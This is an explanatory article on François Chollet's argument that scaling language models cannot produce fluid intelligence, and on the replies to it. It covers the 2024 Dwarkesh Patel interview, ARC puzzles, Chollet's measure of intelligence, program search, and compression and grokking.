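# Can scaling language models produce fluid intelligence? François Chollet's System 1 argument and the replies to it

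## The 2024 exchange and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means making them bigger and using more data and computing power. AI researchers disagree about whether scaling can produce fluid intelligence, psychologists' term for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems that stored knowledge does not answer. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras and was a researcher at Google in 2024, argues that scaling alone cannot produce it. Others expect a large enough model to have it, or to need only modest additions.

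The Dwarkesh Podcast (2024) released the interview *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* on 11 June 2024. In it, Dwarkesh Patel questioned Chollet at length on behalf of people he called scale maximalists. Many of them were his friends, and he said he was partly playing devil's advocate. On the same day, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a prize of a little over $1 million for progress on a set of puzzles Chollet had designed in 2019.

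The central exchange comes about 48 minutes in. Chollet had already conceded that bigger models learn more general ways of reasoning. He had also agreed that a model with a fixed number of parameters has to compress what it learns, so it stores reusable pieces of procedure, which give it some power to generalise. Patel then asked, "Why is that intrinsically limited?" He suggested that a model that keeps learning higher levels of generalisation ought to reach the highest one, and that "the highest level is the fluid intelligence". Chollet replied that "the substrate of your model is a big parametric curve" and that "all you can do with this is local generalization". A little later he added that the field had "all the tools for System 1" and "almost nothing for System 2".

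Some of this vocabulary comes from machine learning and some from psychology, and the argument is hard to judge without it.

### How a language model learns

The simplest parametric curve is a straight line, y = mx + c. Its adjustable numbers, or parameters, are m and c, which set its slope and height. Fitting the line means choosing values for them that bring it close to a set of data points. A neural network is also a continuous function with adjustable parameters, but it has millions or billions of them. A language model takes in text, split into words and pieces of words (tokens) and converted to numbers, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

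Training starts from random parameters. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability p to the token that actually follows, and the training program computes a penalty, the loss, equal to −log p. If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7; if it gave it one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. The program then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves each one slightly that way. This is gradient descent, and in symbols one step is

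θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the average loss over a batch of text, η for a small step size and ∇L for the list of slopes. The method depends on the function being smooth, because otherwise there would be no slope to follow. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the program repeats this step over a huge body of text and other data. Shorter stages follow, in which developers train the model to follow instructions and, in most recent systems, to reason at length before it answers.

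A scaling law describes how the loss, a measure of a model's errors in predicting text, falls as pretraining grows. The simplest form is a power law, L ≈ kC^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Early measurements on language models put α at roughly 0.05, which means that ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. This helps a company decide whether to pay for a larger run, but a lower loss does not by itself show which tasks the model has become able to do. In the interview, Chollet described scaling laws as relating computation to benchmark results, which is looser than the usual technical sense. His complaint holds for either version, because neither loss nor benchmark results directly measure how a model handles something it has not encountered before.

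Once training ends, developers normally freeze the model's parameters. The model can still pick up a task from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt gives ten words of an invented language with their meanings, then a short sentence that uses them, a capable model will usually translate the sentence. The examples affect the model's computation on that prompt but don't change its parameters, so a new conversation starts without them. Patel's friends considered this real and very efficient learning. Chollet emphasized that the parameters are frozen, and said that in ordinary use the model "is not actually learning anything on the fly". He contrasted this with the method of Jack Cole, then a leading competitor on Chollet's puzzles, whose system adjusted the parameters of a copy of its language model to each new puzzle before answering. This technique is now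 called test-time training.

### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced this pair of terms in 1943, in a paper on testing adult intelligence. *Hebb and Cattell* (Richard Brown, 2016) reprints the definitions and uses the two men's letters to show that Cattell had adopted and renamed Donald Hebb's distinction. Hebb had tested patients after brain surgery. One, a 30-year-old man who had lost part of his right temporal lobe, scored well above average on language tests but below average on nonverbal tests, one of which he failed completely. He seemed unimpaired in conversation. Hebb concluded that a person can keep abilities acquired earlier while losing some of the capacity that other tasks demand.

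Cattell defined fluid ability as "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments", meaning any items a person has to compare, new or old. He wrote that it rises until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallised ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". Fluid ability first builds these habits, but using them no longer requires insight.

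John Horn, Cattell's former student and later collaborator, illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear a shoe, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has learned algebra can use crystallised intelligence, calling the number of one-legged patients x and writing x + 2 × ½(100 − x), which equals 100 whatever x is. A child who has never seen algebra might use fluid intelligence to reach the same answer, by noticing that the one-legged patients wear one shoe each and that the two-legged patients, half with two shoes and half with none, also average one each.

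Horn and Cattell published a large test of the distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence in 1966. A reanalysis, *Horn & Cattell (1966)* (2025), still finds the two groupings when it sorts the test scores into two factors. With four factors, visual ability separates from fluid reasoning, so "fluid intelligence" is a summary term for related abilities, and which abilities it covers depends somewhat on the analysis.

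In Cattell's account, people have fluid ability first and acquire skills by using it. Patel hypothesizes that language models develop in the opposite order, with training giving them an enormous stock of skills from which general ability emerges. Nothing in the psychology rules that out for a machine. But it means that we can't safely infer a machine's general ability from its skills, as we can with a person, who must have had the ability to acquire them. Chollet had made much the same point about chess programs.

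The best-known test of fluid intelligence is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a series of wordless puzzles dating from the 1930s. *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* (Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Most items in the standard version show a three-by-three array of abstract drawings with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing drawing from eight options. Under one common rule, the third cell of a row keeps only the shapes that the first two share. If the first cell has a triangle and a circle, and the second has a circle and a square, the third has a circle. A person solves the item by looking for patterns, guessing a rule, checking it against the other rows and applying it to the gap.

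Such a test measures fluid intelligence only while the items are new to the person, which is why Epifania and colleagues advise against circulating them widely. The problem is worse with machines. Chollet (2019) pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a programmer can study the test, work out the abstract form of its problems and write the solution into the software. A high score then reflects the programmer's intelligence. Thomas Evans took a similar approach in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in IQ tests.

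### System 1 and System 2

In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West used the neutral labels System 1 and System 2 for a contrast that a dozen earlier theories of reasoning had each named differently. System 1 is automatic, largely unconscious and undemanding, while System 2 is controlled and analytic and can set aside a problem's context to work on its underlying rules. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) introduced the labels to general readers. It contrasts seeing at once that a face is angry with working out 17 × 24. Güss and Powell (2026) summarize the distinction in the way that is still usual, with System 1 thinking as fast, intuitive and effortless and System 2 thinking as slow, deliberate and effortful. Some psychologists prefer to write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes, and Chollet uses both sets of terms. Evans and Stanovich (2013) define Type 1 processes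 by their autonomy, meaning that they run by themselves once triggered and use little working memory.

Other psychologists reject the scheme. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh argue that there is no good reason to sort thinking into two types, because nobody has shown that the features said to distinguish them (consciousness, efficiency, intention and control) occur together. Defenders led by Gordon Pennycook answered that a dual-process theory needs only one defining feature. Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a feature that correlated with no others would have no predictive value.

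Chollet's argument does not depend on this dispute, because he was describing two kinds of computation that an engineer might build. That description could be sound even if human thought does not divide neatly. He used "System 1" for pattern recognition, intuition and memorisation, and "Type 2" for planning and reasoning, including the ability to find a general rule that fits one or two examples. He said that people always mix the two.

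The objection affects how to interpret evidence about machines, because thinking slowly and deliberately is different from handling new problems. Long division, for example, is slow and effortful but entirely routine. So a model that writes out many steps before answering has one mark of System 2, but it remains to be shown whether it also has the ability Chollet meant, which is closer to fluid intelligence.

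### Levels of generalisation

Chollet uses "generalise" in a broad sense, to mean handling situations that differ from those already encountered. His 2019 paper distinguishes three degrees of generalisation.

*Local generalisation* means handling new cases of a known task after training on examples that cover the task densely. For example, a program generalises locally when it trains on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs and then sorts new photographs of them.

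A system has *broad generalisation* if it can handle a wide range of related tasks within one field, including situations its designers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a household robot that can enter a kitchen it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. He credits this test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

*Extreme generalisation* means handling entirely new tasks, across a wide range of fields, that share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet's only examples of it were living things. People today cope with situations, such as flying an aircraft, that none of their ancestors faced while the species was evolving.

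Chollet matched these degrees to the hierarchy psychologists use for human abilities. Local generalisation corresponds to skill at a particular task, broad generalisation to an ability such as spatial reasoning, and extreme generalisation to general intelligence. In 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad level. When he told Patel that a curve allows only local generalisation, he was placing language models at the bottom of this scale, however many tasks they could do.

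The weak point of the scale is the word "new", because a task can be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who may have prepared the system for it without saying so. Chollet's paper therefore distinguishes generalisation to tasks that are new to the system from what he calls developer-aware generalisation, in which the tasks must also be new to the developers. Even the first condition is hard to check for a language model that has read much of the internet, a point Patel raised himself.

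### A puzzle of the ARC type

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to get around this problem. The original 2019 set, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles, 400 for practice and 600 for evaluation. Chollet kept 200 of the evaluation puzzles private so that nobody could prepare for them. Each puzzle gives a few demonstrations, 3.3 on average, and each demonstration pairs an input grid with its output grid. The grids range from one cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test-taker then sees a new input grid and has to construct its output, including the height and width. An answer counts only if every cell is right. The 2019 rules allowed three attempts, with no feedback beyond right or wrong.

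Here is a made-up puzzle in this style, with two demonstrations.

The first input is a seven-by-seven black grid with a red bar of three cells and four scattered blue cells, none of them touching. The output is a single row of five red cells.

The second input is a six-by-six black grid with a green square of four cells and a separate red bar of two cells. The output is a single row of two green cells.

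After the first demonstration, several rules are still possible. The output might always be red, or always five cells long. The rule cannot be to use the most common colour after black, because the grid has four blue cells and only three red ones. The second demonstration rules out both "always red" and "always five". Both demonstrations fit a rule where the output is a row with one cell for each separate shape, in the colour of the largest shape. The first grid has five shapes and the largest is red, and the second has two and the largest is green.

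The test input is a black eight-by-eight grid with a yellow L of five cells, a blue bar of two cells and a single red cell, none of them touching. There are three shapes and the largest is yellow, so the answer is a single row of three yellow cells.

To solve this puzzle, the solver needed to know only that touching cells of one colour form an object, that objects have sizes, and how to count to five. Chollet calls this kind of knowledge core knowledge, which also includes simple geometry and the idea of acting towards a goal. He tried to design puzzles that require nothing else, and they don't involve language or facts about the world. The hard part is finding the rule from two examples, and that rule is of little help with the next puzzle, which follows a different one. There, the solver might have to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a diagonal line until it rebounds from an obstacle.

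The rule can also be written as a short computer program that finds the connected shapes, counts them, reads the colour of the biggest and draws the row. Program synthesis is the construction of such a program from a few examples, usually by searching through combinations of basic operations until one reproduces every example. Chollet recommended this approach to Patel, with neural networks guiding the search. He also thought that language models fetch stored programs and could not construct the new one that an ARC puzzle requires.

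### Two separate questions

Patel's exchange with Chollet sounds like a single disagreement about scaling, but it contains two.

One question is whether scaling alone is enough. When Patel asked about the highest level of generalisation, he supposed that it might be. On this view, a larger pretrained network would hold increasingly general procedures, until one was general enough to count as fluid intelligence. Chollet said no, arguing that a larger network is still a curve fitted to data. Patel reported that his friends partly agreed with Chollet. They accepted that "scaling is not all you need" and that someone would still have to add System 2 and let models use more computation on each problem.

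Patel's friends disagreed with Chollet about how hard the missing piece would be to add. They thought it would be relatively straightforward, because pretraining had already built up a rich set of representations and developers could use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to favour chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. They expected this to happen within a couple of years. Chollet called the missing piece "the very hard and unobvious part" and thought enlarging the memory was the easy part.

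A person could accept that pretraining alone will never yield fluid intelligence and still expect engineers to supply the rest quickly. This distinction is easy to miss because "scaling" has more than one meaning. In June 2024 it mostly meant larger pretraining runs, but a company can also increase reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses for each answer, and call the whole effort scaling. If a system built this way solved unfamiliar problems, that would count against Chollet's judgement of the difficulty, but his claim about pretraining alone could still be true. When Patel put the two-year forecast to him, Chollet first replied that it was "an empirical question so we'll see".

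## The case that a fitted curve cannot reach fluid intelligence

Chollet had made the core of this case by July 2017, almost a year before OpenAI released its first GPT model. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the blog of his Keras library, he described neural networks as surprisingly simple parametric models that learn by gradient descent. The argument he gave Patel in 2024 builds on that description in four steps. First, skill is different from intelligence. Second, a fitted curve is reliable only near its data. Third, a language model therefore reuses stored programs and does not compose new ones. Fourth, no stock of stored programs is enough, because the range of possible tasks is unlimited and the world keeps changing.

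### Skill and intelligence

Programmers can make a machine good at a task by writing the solution into it, as Thomas Evans did with ANALOGY, or by training it on so many examples that it later encounters little that is unfamiliar. Chollet therefore thinks that people who infer a machine's intelligence from its skill confuse a process with its output. Knoop and Chollet's talk *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024) compares skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect any two places when somebody needs a road.

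Chollet's 2019 paper turns this into a definition: intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzle competition, still uses it, and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Without most of its subscripts, the formula is

I = Avg over T [ w_T · Σ_C p_C · GD / (P + E) ]

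The average runs over the tasks T in the chosen range, and w_T reflects the level of skill required at each task and how much that skill is worth. C is a curriculum, a course of training that brings the system up to the required level, and p_C is its probability. The main idea is in the fraction at the end, whose three terms use a standard measure of information from computer science, the length of the shortest program that produces something.

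*Generalisation difficulty* (GD) measures the gap between the training examples and the task. A programmer could start with the simplest program that does as well as possible on the training examples and add only what it needs to do the whole task adequately. GD is the size of that addition as a fraction of the full solution.

*Priors* (P) are the fraction of the solution that the system already contains when training starts.

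*Experience* (E) is the relevant information that reaches the system during training and that it does not already have, on the same scale.

Suppose the shortest adequate solution is 100 bits long, and the simplest program that fits the training examples lacks 40 of them, so GD is 0.4. One system starts with 30 bits and learns the task after receiving the other 70. Its fraction is 0.4 / (0.3 + 0.7), or 0.4. Another system also starts with 30 bits but retains so little that it has to receive the other 70 five times. Its fraction is 0.4 / (0.3 + 3.5), or about 0.1, although both systems end up equally skilled.

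If the training examples cover a task so thoroughly that the shortest program fitting them can also do the task, its generalization difficulty (GD) is zero, and the task adds nothing to the score however well the system performs. This is why Chollet gives little weight to the exam-style benchmarks on which language models improved so quickly. Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program, so Chollet uses it as a guide to designing tests such as ARC.

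Chollet's formula counts information and has no term for computation, so a system could use an enormous amount of computation on two examples and still score well. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compares the costs of systems with similar accuracy on Chollet's puzzles, finds that their efficiency differs more than a thousandfold, and treats this as support for his definition. But cost efficiency is different from the efficiency with information that the formula measures.

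Critics have questioned whether Chollet's definition captures intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built from one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. These objections matter less to Chollet's disagreement with Patel, because Patel agreed that generalisation was the basis of intelligence and said the crux was how much the models were already generalising.

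### What a curve does between and beyond its data

The definition alone does not rule out neural networks, since a network that learned new tasks from a few examples would score well. Chollet thinks they can't do this because of how a fitted curve generalises.

Suppose a program learns to square numbers from the whole numbers 0 to 10 and their squares. It joins the eleven points with straight lines, and one common type of neural network also builds its curve from straight pieces. This works well between the points, where the program gives 12.5 for the square of 3.5 and the right answer is 12.25. For 20 it has no data nearby, so it extends the last line and gives 290 instead of 400. More points between 0 and 10 would improve the answer for 3.5 but would barely help with 20. A program that multiplies the number by itself is right for every number, and somebody could find it from two or three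 examples.

Interpolation means estimating values between known points, and it needs what Chollet calls a dense sampling of the situations the system will face. Language models convert words into positions in a space with thousands of dimensions, where words with related meanings lie close together, and they interpolate between these positions rather than between strings of letters. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (Chollet, 2023) begins its explanation with word2vec, a small language system that Google researchers built in 2013. If you take the position for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", you land near "queen", although nobody had trained the system to do such arithmetic. A language model learns a far richer space, and a point between two stored items can be a sensible text that nobody has written. So interpolation can produce new things, and Chollet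 told Patel that it "can absolutely be creative".

Chollet thinks curve fitting works badly for exact rules. *Future of AI* (2025), a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives the example of adding two numbers written digit by digit. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of examples becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes. Chollet argues that it estimates answers from similar sums and has not learned the procedure children learn in primary school. A smooth curve suits problems where a small change in the input makes a small change in the output, but carrying can make one changed digit in the question change every digit of the answer. For example, 499 + 500 is 999, but 499 + 501 is 1000. The chapter puts the accuracy of leading language models on addition at about 70 per cent when they don't run code, but it doesn't name the models or say how long the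 numbers were, so the figure is hard to use as evidence.

The same chapter compares two ways of landing a rocket on the moon. A network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, whereas people can work out a physical theory and succeed in one or a few attempts. The comparison leaves out the centuries of other people's experiments that rocket engineers rely on. Patel made a similar point about mathematics, which children learn through years of drill. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs building blocks and that much of what people learn at school is memorisation. But he insisted that people can also use what they remember to handle something they have never practised.

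### Fetching a program and composing one

Chollet therefore describes a language model as a continuous database that holds both facts and millions of "vector programs", functions that transform one piece of text into another. The prompt works as a query. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite in the style of" point to a program, and the poem and Shakespeare's name are its inputs. Slightly different wording points to a slightly different program, which he thinks is why small changes to a prompt can change the quality of the answer.

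When Patel offered a school mathematics problem as evidence of reasoning, Chollet replied that the word had two meanings. The problem was to find how many students in a class of 30 are not 11, 12 or 13 years old, if one-tenth are 11, one-fifth are 12 and one-third are 13. A solver who already has the template, "subtract these fractions of the total from the total", only has to put in the numbers: 30 − 3 − 6 − 10 = 11. Chollet was willing to call this reasoning, and named it program fetching. In the other kind, program synthesis, the solver has no suitable template and has to build a new program from pieces of old ones. Synthesis is much harder, and he said language models weren't doing it.

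The boundary is less sharp than the two names suggest. One of Chollet's examples of a database lookup is a request to explain how to sort a list in Python and to answer like a pirate. On his own account, the model retrieves the explanation and then applies a program that changes its style. This combines two stored items in a way that may not appear in the training data. In the interview he treated the difference as one of depth, and said that a language model adapted to a puzzle makes shallow combinations from a huge stock of parts. That position is easier to defend than the textbook's more absolute claim that classic deep learning models have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time".

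Patel's main complaint was that Chollet could describe any success as memorisation. If a model handled something new, Chollet would call it interpolation, though everyone would call it learning in a child. Chollet needed evidence that did not depend on labels, so he pointed to failures on simple but unfamiliar problems. These included ciphers that models could decode only with common settings and, above all, the ARC puzzles. Programs that solve ARC puzzles are usually very short, so a system that could compose new programs at all should be able to write some of them.

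Patel suggested that the middle layers of a large network might be searching for programs by combining simpler learned circuits. Chollet answered, "Possibly. Why not?", but asked why, in that case, the models could not solve ARC. He did not say that the form of a network ruled the idea out, so his argument depended on the models' results.

### Why a bigger stock would not be enough

Patel also asked why a model would need to handle new problems when it had already read almost everything. Chollet replied that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so a system trained on millions of them has covered practically none of it. The world also changes every day, so developers can't collect examples of every situation a model will face.

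He supported this with a conjecture about evolution. Insects survive with behaviour largely fixed in their genes. If the human environment had been equally predictable, evolution could have found the right responses and fixed them in our genes too. It produced brains that learn instead, because no fixed list of responses would have been good enough. Chollet compared intelligence to finding a route across a partly hidden map in a computer game. A player who could see the whole map, and knew it would never change, could memorise the best path between every pair of points.

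The infinite number of tasks does not by itself rule out a finite system. A short program for addition handles infinitely many sums, and human memory is finite too. Chollet explains how people cope with his kaleidoscope hypothesis, which holds that the world's variety comes from endless combinations of a fairly small number of basic patterns. A person from the seventeenth century who saw a jet, for example, might describe it as a big, noisy metal bird that doesn't flap its wings. On this view, a person with a finite stock of ideas can handle an unlimited range of situations by recombining them. The last step of the argument therefore depends on the one before it. If language models can recombine their stored patterns deeply enough, a changing world is no more of an obstacle to them than to people.

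### Deep learning and program search compared

Chollet's proposed remedy is discrete program search, the method of program synthesis he recommended to Patel. It is "discrete" because the programs are built from separate operations, such as "count the shapes", with no gradations between them. He considers the method a form of machine learning because the computer finds the program itself, and he thinks its strengths and weaknesses are the reverse of deep learning's.

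| | Deep learning | Discrete program search |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the model | A continuous curve with adjustable parameters | A graph of basic operations, much like a short computer program |
| Learning method | Gradient descent, which follows slopes towards a better fit | Combinatorial search, which tries programs until one reproduces all the examples |
| Need for data | Very large, with examples throughout the range of situations | Very small; one or two examples can be enough |
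| Need for computation | Efficient, because the slopes show which way to go | Enormous, because the number of candidates multiplies with every step |

Program search can work with so few examples because even one example rules out most short programs. If several programs pass, a common rule is to prefer the shortest. Chollet told Patel that the shortest program generalises best, a principle known as minimum description length. But failed programs give almost no guidance for the search. When a fitted curve is slightly wrong, the slope of its error shows how to improve it, while a program with one wrong operation may produce nonsense that gives no hint of how close it was.

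According to Chollet, researchers who used program search on ARC typically gave their systems 100 to 200 basic operations. If a system has 150 operations and the solution has five steps, about as many as the made-up puzzle in the previous section needs, there are 150⁵, or about 7.6 × 10¹⁰, candidate programs, assuming any operation can fill any step. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need 21 hours to try them all. A sixth step would raise that to more than four months, and a seventh to more than fifty years. Researchers call this combinatorial explosion. The true count depends on how the operations fit together, since many combinations make no sense and some operations need several inputs, but it grows in the same way.

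Now suppose that a neural network takes the puzzle and the unfinished program as input and keeps only the five most promising operations at each step. That leaves 5⁵, or 3,125, candidates, about 24 million times fewer. The network doesn't have to produce the whole solution, but it must not discard an operation that the solution needs. If it keeps the right one 90 per cent of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, it keeps all five only 59 per cent of the time. If it instead kept ten operations at each step and included the right one 98 per cent of the time, the search would have 100,000 candidates and would succeed in about 90 per cent of cases.

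### The System 1 claim and the hybrid

The comparison explains what Chollet meant when he said that the field had all the tools for System 1 and almost nothing for System 2. A trained network makes quick, approximate judgements based on similarity to past cases. For System 2, a machine must build an explicit procedure and check that it works. Program search does this, and it was the best-performing method on ARC before Cole's language model, but the field had no way to search deeply without an impossible amount of computation.

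In their talk, Knoop and Chollet describe the same division as two kinds of abstraction. Value-centric abstraction compares things by distance. Two photographs of cats are close together in a network's learned space, so the network can group them under a typical cat. Program-centric abstraction compares structures and requires an exact match. For example, a function that adds up the prices in a shopping basket and one that adds up the stages of a journey look unrelated, but a programmer can see that they have the same structure and replace both with a single function. Chollet thinks that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are excellent at value-centric abstraction and poorly suited to program-centric abstraction. He still used this division in a later talk, covered in The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*.

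Chollet wanted to combine program search with neural networks, much as people combine step-by-step reasoning with intuition. A chess player, for example, uses intuition to choose which lines of play to calculate move by move. Chollet's hybrid would have program search as its outer structure and neural networks inside it. One network would turn the raw input into separate objects that programs can work on. A second would suggest the next operation, and a third would judge whether an unfinished program looked promising or whether the search should go back and try something else. The system would also draw on a library of components, some ordinary code and some neural networks.

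AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten leading human players at Go, already had part of this design when Chollet discussed it in a 2017 companion blog post, *The future of deep learning*. Its networks learned from data to evaluate positions and suggest moves, but human programmers had written the search procedure around them. Chollet expected later systems to learn such procedures themselves.

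For ARC, he suggested two ways a network could provide the intuition. It could learn a map of possible grids, with similar grids close together. A straight line on this map from the input grid to the output grid would pass near some intermediate grids, which would suggest the steps of a program. Or the network could learn a map of possible programs and direct the search to a promising region. He compared both to planning a journey on the Paris metro. Working out every possible route is slow, but a traveller with a map can see roughly which direction to go and check only a few lines.

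The proposal was broad enough to include systems in which a language model writes a Python program for a puzzle and a computer runs it. Chollet called such systems legitimate when Patel asked about them. Ryan Greenblatt, a competitor, had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and then checked them against the demonstrations. In a system like this, the language model supplies nearly all the ideas, and the search is little more than repeated attempts. Knoop objected that accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. That objection concerns efficiency and doesn't show that the model had merely retrieved existing programs.

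### What Chollet concedes

Chollet told Patel that he had been saying for years that scaling up deep learning would "keep paying off" but would not lead to AGI. He was less positive about the returns in December 2017, when he said, as quoted in Marcus's *Deep Learning*, that vision and speech, where deep learning had brought the biggest improvements, had already reached diminishing returns.

Chollet also accepts that a system without intelligence could do a lot of paid work. He thinks memorisation can automate almost any work that does not change, as long as developers can describe it or collect enough examples of it. An AI system's economic value therefore can't settle the dispute. It would count against him only if the work regularly involved problems the system had not been prepared for, and outsiders rarely know enough about the training data to judge that.

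Chollet said that scaling up a model's memory doesn't increase its intelligence "one bit", but he conceded that larger models learn more general ways of reasoning. When Patel said that language models cover the earliest part of a spectrum leading to AGI, Chollet answered "I think so". These statements are consistent only if a model's stored programs can become more general without the model getting any better at making new ones. A larger model would then have programs that are useful in more situations, but would be no better at combining them. Patel doubted that the generality of stored programs and the ability to make new ones would stay separate. A sufficiently general stored program might itself be a program for learning new tasks.

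### A strong reading and a weak reading

Chollet's statements can be read as making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that no system made only of neural networks can reach fluid intelligence. The weak claim is that a network cannot reach it if its parameters are frozen and it answers in a single pass, without searching or learning while it works on the problem.

Several passages support the strong reading. When Patel asked why generalisation should stop at a certain level, Chollet blamed the curve and said that going further required "a different type of model". In the 2024 talk he called the failure to adapt "an intrinsic limitation of the curve-fitting paradigm" and said it applied to all deep learning. Deep Learning with Python goes further, saying that for most tasks either no network of reasonable size can do the task or gradient descent may not find one that can.

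Other passages fit only the weak reading. In the interview, Chollet called Cole's test-time training "effectively a form of program synthesis" and said that it and discrete program search were the same thing at different ends of a spectrum. But Cole's system was a neural network that adapted to each puzzle by gradient descent. If that counts as program synthesis, a fitted curve can do it, and language models had been held back by the way people used them. The textbook also says that models cannot compose new programs "on their own" when they answer, but it lists test-time training and searching through chains of reasoning as ways to make up for this. By 2025 Chollet's wording was narrower still. His abstract for a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, says that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization", which does not rule out other uses of neural networks.

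The human brain is also a difficulty for the strong reading. Patel pointed out that whatever program synthesis people do, they do with connected neurons. Chollet agreed, and said that the difference was a matter of degree and that a general system needs to search "to quite some depth". Someone who holds the strong reading therefore has to say which difference between brains and artificial networks matters. There are many such differences, so the comparison doesn't show that artificial networks can also do program synthesis.

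Other critics have also based their case on the substrate. In the 2018 paper that quoted Chollet on diminishing returns, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning must be supplemented with other techniques to reach general intelligence. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on an older debate about systematicity, the fact that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". It argues that nothing in a neural network's design guarantees this ability, so developers have to add it by further means. This is weaker than Chollet's strong claim, because a network can learn an ability that its design does not guarantee. The paper also cites the persistent difficulty of ARC for large networks, but newer models have made that evidence out of date.

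Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The article also reports that his company is building "world models" meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. LeCun's main objection is to learning from text, not to curve fitting. He thinks text contains less about the world than a young child takes in by watching it. The world models he favours are also neural networks trained by gradient descent, so they are fitted curves too. If they succeeded, the strong reading of Chollet's argument would be wrong.

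Reasoning models, which now matter most to the dispute, fall between the two readings. Their parameters don't change while they answer, but they write out a long chain of thought, and each new word becomes part of the input for the next pass through the network. They can therefore try an approach, detect that it has failed and start again, even though the only learned component is still a fitted curve. If such a model solved genuinely new problems, that would refute the strong reading but not the weak one.

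## The case that scaling leads to fluid intelligence

Chollet accepts that a model with a fixed number of parameters has to compress what it learns, and Patel built his case on this point. One program that handles many tasks takes up less room than a separate program for each, so a model with limited room should end up with increasingly general programs. Patel expected that as developers added data and parameters, a model would generalise within one skill, then across several, and finally acquire a procedure for learning skills it had never practised, which would be "what we might call fluid intelligence".

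Researchers have tested parts of this argument on small networks, showing that training can replace memorised answers with a general rule and that a network can learn a method for learning. It is harder to show that a bigger network does these things better, because extra parameters also make it easier to memorise.

### Compression and the shortest description

Suppose a model has to store programs for many related tasks, and each separate program takes 1,000 bits. A general program for the whole family takes 90,000 bits, plus 100 bits to specify each task. For ten tasks, the separate programs take far less space, at 10,000 bits against 91,000. At 100 tasks the totals are equal, and at 1,000 tasks the general program needs 190,000 bits while the separate ones need a million. The saving depends on the number of different tasks, so repeating the same ten tasks a million times would not change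 it.

This is the reasoning behind minimum description length, the principle that Chollet cited in favour of short programs. It recommends the hypothesis H with the smallest value of

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D | H) is the length of whatever someone must add to it to recover the data D exactly. A table of every answer needs no additions but is very long. A rule that is too simple is short but leaves many errors to list. The shortest total tends to generalise well, because a short rule that fits a lot of data is unlikely to fit it by accident.

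Language models have far too little room to store their training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 3.6 gigabytes. One model of that size learned from about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. Models trained on real text memorised particular passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share. This is what the compression argument predicts, but the patterns could be as basic as spelling and grammar, so the result doesn't show how general the learned procedures become.

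### Grokking

Patel cited grokking, a delayed jump from memorised answers to a general rule, as evidence that neural networks can go beyond memorising. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described it in *Grokking* after training small transformers, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in tables of modular arithmetic. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The researchers replaced every number with an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes just before 6.

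In their best-known run, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 training steps it got almost all of that half right, but it did no better than chance on the other half. Its accuracy on the unseen half improved very little until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right. The networks never learned to fill in some other tables. Even when trained on 95 per cent of the entries for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised those entries.

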